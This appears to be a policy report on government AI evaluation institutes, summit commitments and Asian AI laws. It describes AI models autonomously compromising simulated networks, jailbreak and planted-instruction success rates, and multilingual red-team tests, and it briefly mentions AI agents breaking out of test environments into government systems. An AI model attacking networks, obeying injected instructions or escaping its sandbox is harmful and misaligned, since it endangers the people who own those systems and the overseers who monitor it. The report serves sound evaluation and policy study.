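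The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part. About a month later, in May, AISI found that a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but the first solution of Cooling Tower could not. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI saw these skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, developers cannot easily avoid them by not training models for hacking.

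### Zero Energy

AISI predicted in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find weaknesses that AISI did not know about.

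AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The task was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

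The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Software on the simulated machines looked for malicious activity, but no person or AI system was there to respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the updates released since September. Unlike most organisations' networks,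 the simulated one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The experiment therefore does not show that the models could have got in unaided from the internet. It is still strong evidence of what they could do from a foothold inside, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs also imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions, a much firmer result than April's three in ten.

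AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it thought a larger budget or human guidance for the agent might improve the results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### Access without power

AISI cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. The developer decides which version to hand over, how long the testers have, and what to do about the results. On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy. They included having no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee pointed to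 recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement say that companies give more access to evaluators they trust. A company may show an unreleased model to researchers who want to help fix it, but hide it from a regulator with the power to issue fines. Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI let AISI test its strongest models without their cyber safeguards, and AISI tested a newer version of Mythos within weeks of the first. Britain is also a small market for these companies, most of which are based in the United States, and they could respond to severe demands by releasing their models in Britain later or not at all. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but described AISI's path as delicate now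 that calls for regulation are growing.

AISI does not want to become a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with companies that could later inform formal standards. It also warned that risks now emerge earlier, while models are still being built. Testing shortly before release comes too late to address those risks, but companies have less reason to invite outsiders in during development.

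Dependence on the companies could also make AISI reluctant to embarrass them. It has still published unflattering results, reporting that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not name the models, so customers could not tell which one's safeguards had taken hours to break and which one's had taken ten minutes. AISI does name models in its reports on hacking skill, where a high score may even help a developer advertise. There is no evidence that companies have made AISI suppress a result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if they had.

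The argument from trust is much weaker against a right of access than against a power to block releases. A legal right of access would add little burden for cooperative companies, which already let AISI test their models, and would matter mainly when a company refused. AISI could keep the results confidential, as it often does now. Blocking a release would require better evidence than capability tests alone provide. Zero Energy, for example, showed what two models could do without safeguards on a simulated network, but a decision about release would also depend on how well the safeguards work and how real defenders respond.

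### The unpassed frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After it won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not list an AI bill. Ministers later spoke of making the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and giving the institute more independence from government, but they kept postponing the bill.

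In September 2026, the Prime Minister told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures that, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), included changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

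None of this gave AISI the powers that the Commons committee found missing five weeks later. More than two years after the King's Speech, Parliament had not passed a frontier AI law, and AISI's access still depended on the companies' consent.

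## The US institute and its change of mission

The United States set up its testing body at about the same time as Britain and gave it the same name. On November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, its standards agency. No act of Congress created the institute, so the next administration could rename it and give it new work.

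### Agreements and first tests

NIST writes voluntary standards and does not regulate, which made it easier for companies to cooperate. In August 2024 the institute signed its early-access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had already agreed to work with its British counterpart. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, the two governments planned to develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a public model.

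They soon tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI published the second of these joint evaluations on December 18, 2024. Both evaluations covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best earlier model. The o1 model solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison solved. Another test scored models on how much they improved a machine-learning program, with 0% meaning no improvement and 100% the best that humans had achieved. Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model.

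The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Sonnet, and most of the jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards. The scores were less conclusive, because a lead of four on only 40 challenges is too small to establish a general advantage in hacking, and the testers had limited time. Neither institute judged whether a model was safe to release. The tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased commercial model and publish numbers about it, which the US institute has rarely done for an American model since.

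### The renaming of June 2025

The institute survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's order, but it lost staff and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in early 2025. Lawfare found the departures unsurprising, since Biden had created the institute to support an approach centred on reducing risk. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

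Under Biden, the institute was founded to support standards for safe and secure models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places to test for emerging risks, which officials said included threats to individual rights. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps voluntary standards and voluntary testing agreements but leaves out content authentication and individual rights. The centre is now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also adds work that a safety institute would not normally do: assessing foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour, tracking international competition, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

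The word "demonstrable" can help a small team avoid spending time on remote scenarios. It could also lead the team to neglect a danger until someone has demonstrated it. Loss of control is the obvious example, because the mandate does not list it and tests for it are less mature than tests for hacking.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, gave CAISI more specific assignments. The centre was to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for whether they could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It was also to look for weaknesses and foreign influence that might result from using adversaries' AI in American infrastructure, write evaluation guidelines for other agencies, and help develop security standards for data centres. The plan also asked for research on censorship in Chinese models and their agreement with Communist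 Party talking points, to be published "as appropriate". It separately told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's attention to weapons risks, standards, and research on understanding and controlling models, all of which would have fit the old institute's mission. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe suggested that CAISI's evaluations might eventually lead to rules if they exposed risks that existing regulators could address.

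### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones. The first, which NIST released in September 2025, compared three leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

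Some of these comparisons are open to objection. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights but used the closed American models through their developers' services, so filters around the American models may explain part of the gap in security. The comparison is still relevant to a business choosing between the two, since anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets them without a developer's filters, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model. The test of political narratives was one-sided because it looked for Chinese government positions but not American ones. CAISI also has instructions to promote American AI, which gives it an interest in a poor result for DeepSeek and makes it more important that outsiders can repeat the tests.

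Later reports gave more attention to the gap between US and Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that this model, from Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers DeepSeek's next major model, which CAISI tested in April 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged another Chinese model, released in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in cyber skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. This implies that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four months in cyber skills.

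The American and British institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. One of the two main tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each into a working attack, and gets credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

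The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. There were again no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

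To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

Suppose a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, so its odds of solving each one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of them. A model 200 points higher would have odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solve about 76%.

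A single score of this kind can hide large differences between tests. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 in AISI's April results. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Estimates of how many months behind Chinese models are therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

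The Kimi K3 assessment avoided one weakness of the DeepSeek comparison because the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, so the results compare the models' abilities. The testers also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The report has no matching result for the American models with their safeguards on, so it cannot show how much better protected they were.

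### Newer agreements with developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new mandate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through a taskforce on AI and national security that the institute set up under Biden.

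The agreements remain voluntary, and CAISI has published reports on only a few of its evaluations, so the public still depends largely on the companies for information about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the developers themselves or by outside firms they have chosen. CAISI could provide an independent check, but only the government could use it as long as the results stay private.

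### Money, leadership and legal basis

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute has about eight times as much. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources because testing experts can easily earn more at private companies.

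Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed a bill to make the centre permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte thought the centre needed about $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of specialist technical staff. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise the centre again.

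The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 officials removed Collin Burns four days after he started. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributed this to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department promised a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still unfilled in November.

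By then CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had adopted "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Control was also moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials from the centre would move there and work under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political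 staff might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expected the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but the centre has no permanent director or founding statute to protect it from political pressure.

### Classified testing or public science

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the central role in measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order's plans for secure deployment mention NIST only as one of the agencies to consult. CAISI was not among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns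 Three Months After Appointment*.

The NSA thus now decides which models count as dangerous attackers, but it has not taken over all testing. CAISI keeps its agreements with developers and its unclassified work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. In October, Reuters still described it as having a role in the government's testing of models before deployment. How the two agencies divide the tests is not public.

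The NSA has advantages as a tester. It knows from intelligence how foreign hackers operate and which systems they attack, so its tests can be closer to a real operation than a public benchmark. Its test tasks are secret, so they stay out of training data, as AISI's unpublished tasks do. Keeping the results secret also stops attackers from learning which models are best at which kinds of attack while defenders are still fixing the weaknesses.

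The main drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot find its mistakes. CAISI published its methods, so anyone can question the DeepSeek comparison or notice that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark. Software companies, hospitals and allied governments also need to know what new models can do, and most of them cannot see classified results. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and may prefer to keep a useful technique secret. Its benchmarks under the order cover cyber capability, so they will not help with biological risks or loss of control.

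This dispute became public within days of the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, but he argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

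CAISI still published some work during the pause. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment in July, the Kimi K3 results two weeks later, and a page on GLM-5.3 after that model's release in August. Press reports in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" were therefore too broad. Some findings did disappear, however. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had called for that research.

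The government has been no more open about the wider testing scheme. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a September lawsuit over this secrecy. The plaintiff, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, reached an agreement with the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to produce key documents.

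Much of this secrecy is unnecessary for security. An agency can keep its test tasks secret and still publish the number of tasks, the test conditions, the scores and their uncertainty, as the Kimi K3 assessment largely did. An agency has a stronger case for delaying results on a newly discovered method of attack until defenders have had time to respond.

### How much the work changed

The testing changed less than the institute's name. Under voluntary agreements, the old institute tested whether models could help with hacking and biology, often alongside British colleagues. Its successor does the same with more models from more companies. Newer projects also cover subjects that Biden's officials would have called safety. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The centre has also published practices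 for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a public benchmark for chemical risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

The purpose of the work changed much more. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's priorities as spreading AI through the economy, encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment comes close to the original mission. The centre's publications reflect these priorities. In NIST's list of the centre's output since the renaming, every assessment devoted to a particular company's models concerns a Chinese developer, even though the centre's 2026 agreements give it early access to the most capable American models.

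## Summits, the network of institutes and Asian laws

Since 2023, governments have held summits on the risks of advanced AI, and the British and American institutes have worked with institutes in other countries on how to test for those risks. The summits have produced declarations and company promises but no treaty. Binding rules have come from individual governments, and those of Japan, South Korea and China are very different from one another.

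### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but accepted no duty to regulate. Participants also commissioned a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. In a separate session, leading companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release.

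Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. There, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most specific promise of the series. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that all 16 said they would publish their frameworks before the next summit. Ten governments and the EU also signed a statement on cooperation in safety science, which led to a network of institutes later that year.

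France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs, energy use and access to the technology. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did too little on national security.

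Both countries endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described the summit as the first in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) counted 88 endorsements, including those of China and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and international organisations. Secure and trusted AI is one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the declaration promotes "voluntary, non-binding" principles, but that the American delegation still warned against centralised global control.

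Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. A Swiss minister announced the dates in July 2026 at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported a budget of almost six million Swiss francs. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of carrying out the government's aims.

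### Who kept the Seoul promise

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

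METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without the promised framework: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral AI, the leading European developer. IBM had only summarised its existing rules for AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The commitments also covered what the frameworks should contain, and METR checked each one. Nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So on a strict reading of the commitments, 6 of 20 companies had put the main elements in writing. METR did not check whether they followed them.

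*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. This standard is much higher than the one the companies had accepted in Seoul, so the scores show how far they are from mature practice in other industries rather than how badly they broke their commitments. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, xAI failed although it had published a framework. The other two failing companies were Mistral, which came last, and DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments.

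The promise still had some effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies, and the number rose to twelve in little more than a year. Lawmakers in California and the EU could then base legal duties on a practice that the largest developers had already adopted, which made it harder for those developers to call the duties unworkable.

### The international network

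The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes its members as technical organisations. They come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network has no power over companies or its own members, and most of its work is on how to test models.

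In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, and the network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The network's work changed little because it had focused on measurement from the start.

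The network's first joint exercise showed why measurement needed the attention. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On primary-school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 96.4% in the American one and 94.8% in the British one. After the teams shared their code and read each other's logs, they found that their software extracted the model's final answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

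The scores varied more on a reading test that included unanswerable questions: 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it only in the United States.

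The network has since tried to reduce such differences. Early in 2026 its members agreed on some basic rules, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members did not agree on how much to disclose when a test concerns a dangerous ability. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make results comparable, and ways to get a model's best performance.

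### A joint test in ten languages

Companies do most of their safety training and testing in English, so the network's second exercise checked whether safeguards also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore led. It covered two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

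The organisers took 699 prompts from existing English test sets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks or similar attempts to override a model's instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and included some harmless requests. The participating institutes translated the prompts, often by machine at first, and had native speakers check them, although some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third AI model and people in the participating countries then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the human judgement counted when it differed from the model's.

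On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which model got which score. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Privacy was an exception, because both models protected it less well in English than in some other languages.

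The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

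Errors of this size matter because the organisers were looking for differences of 10 to 15%. A judge that is wrong about nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers, and usually too lenient, could hide the whole gap between Japanese and English. The true disagreement between the judge and the annotators may have been even larger. After feedback from this exercise, the organisers kept the AI judge's verdicts off the annotators' main sheet in the next one to avoid influencing them.

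Human judgement also had problems. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture rather than translating them literally, trying several AI judges, and running each test more than once. Their results come from a single run per language, with few annotators, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

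### Testing agents together

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents could call simulated tools, such as an email program. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, far below those in the language test. The AI judges also did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

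The low pass rates do not all reflect dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. In Farsi, a lack of ability sometimes made a model look safer. One model resisted malicious instructions hidden in its material better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian annotators suspected that it could not follow the Farsi instructions. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A weak model's safety score can therefore be a poor predictor of how safe its successor will be.

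Britain led the other part, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and Claude Mythos Preview later kept improving at far larger budgets. The teams also found that faults in the simulated computers had affected between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

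### Other national institutes

Most members of the network have much smaller institutes than Britain's. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University and has specialised in joint testing and in testing whole products rather than models alone. Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. It argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as tasks that involve weapons. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing bodies for cybersecurity, computer science and product testing, and is not a new agency. It advises evaluators with small budgets to ask first which decision a test could change.

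Australia joined the network before it had a dedicated institute. Its government announced one in November 2025, to open in early 2026. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that distributes research among universities and other partners, but has remained outside the network. None of these institutes can stop a company from releasing a model.

### Japan: promotion without penalties

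Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mainly promotes research and wider use of AI. It created a headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, to write a national plan for AI. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fine for refusing. If someone's use of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate, give advice and publish what it finds.

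The technical guidance comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 inside an existing information technology agency. It has published non-binding guides on what a safety evaluation should cover and how to organise a red team.

Supporters of this approach pointed out that Japanese people and companies used generative AI much less than those in the United States or China, and ministers wanted to make the country the friendliest in the world for developing it. Supporters also argued that existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data covered most known harms, that new penalties were justified only for harms those laws could not reach, and that a detailed statute would soon be out of date. Critics replied that people in Japan were also anxious about AI, and that advice would not restrain a company determined to ignore it.

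Japan's government has so far relied on requests. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of Japanese cartoons and games with its video generator, Sora 2. In January 2026 it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but several other governments were also pressing it to do so, some of which could impose fines, so the episode is weak evidence that requests alone are enough. Japan's method is also untested on a frontier developer that refuses to explain how it handles a dangerous capability, which is where the lack of a penalty would matter most.

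### South Korea: a broad law with a delay

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, describes it as a framework that both promotes and regulates the industry. The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and adds duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. It also gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in statute, which the British and American institutes lack.

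The duties for frontier models apply at 10^26 FLOP of training computation, the same level as in Biden's order and California's law. Under the Korean decree, they apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and its risks have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met the conditions.

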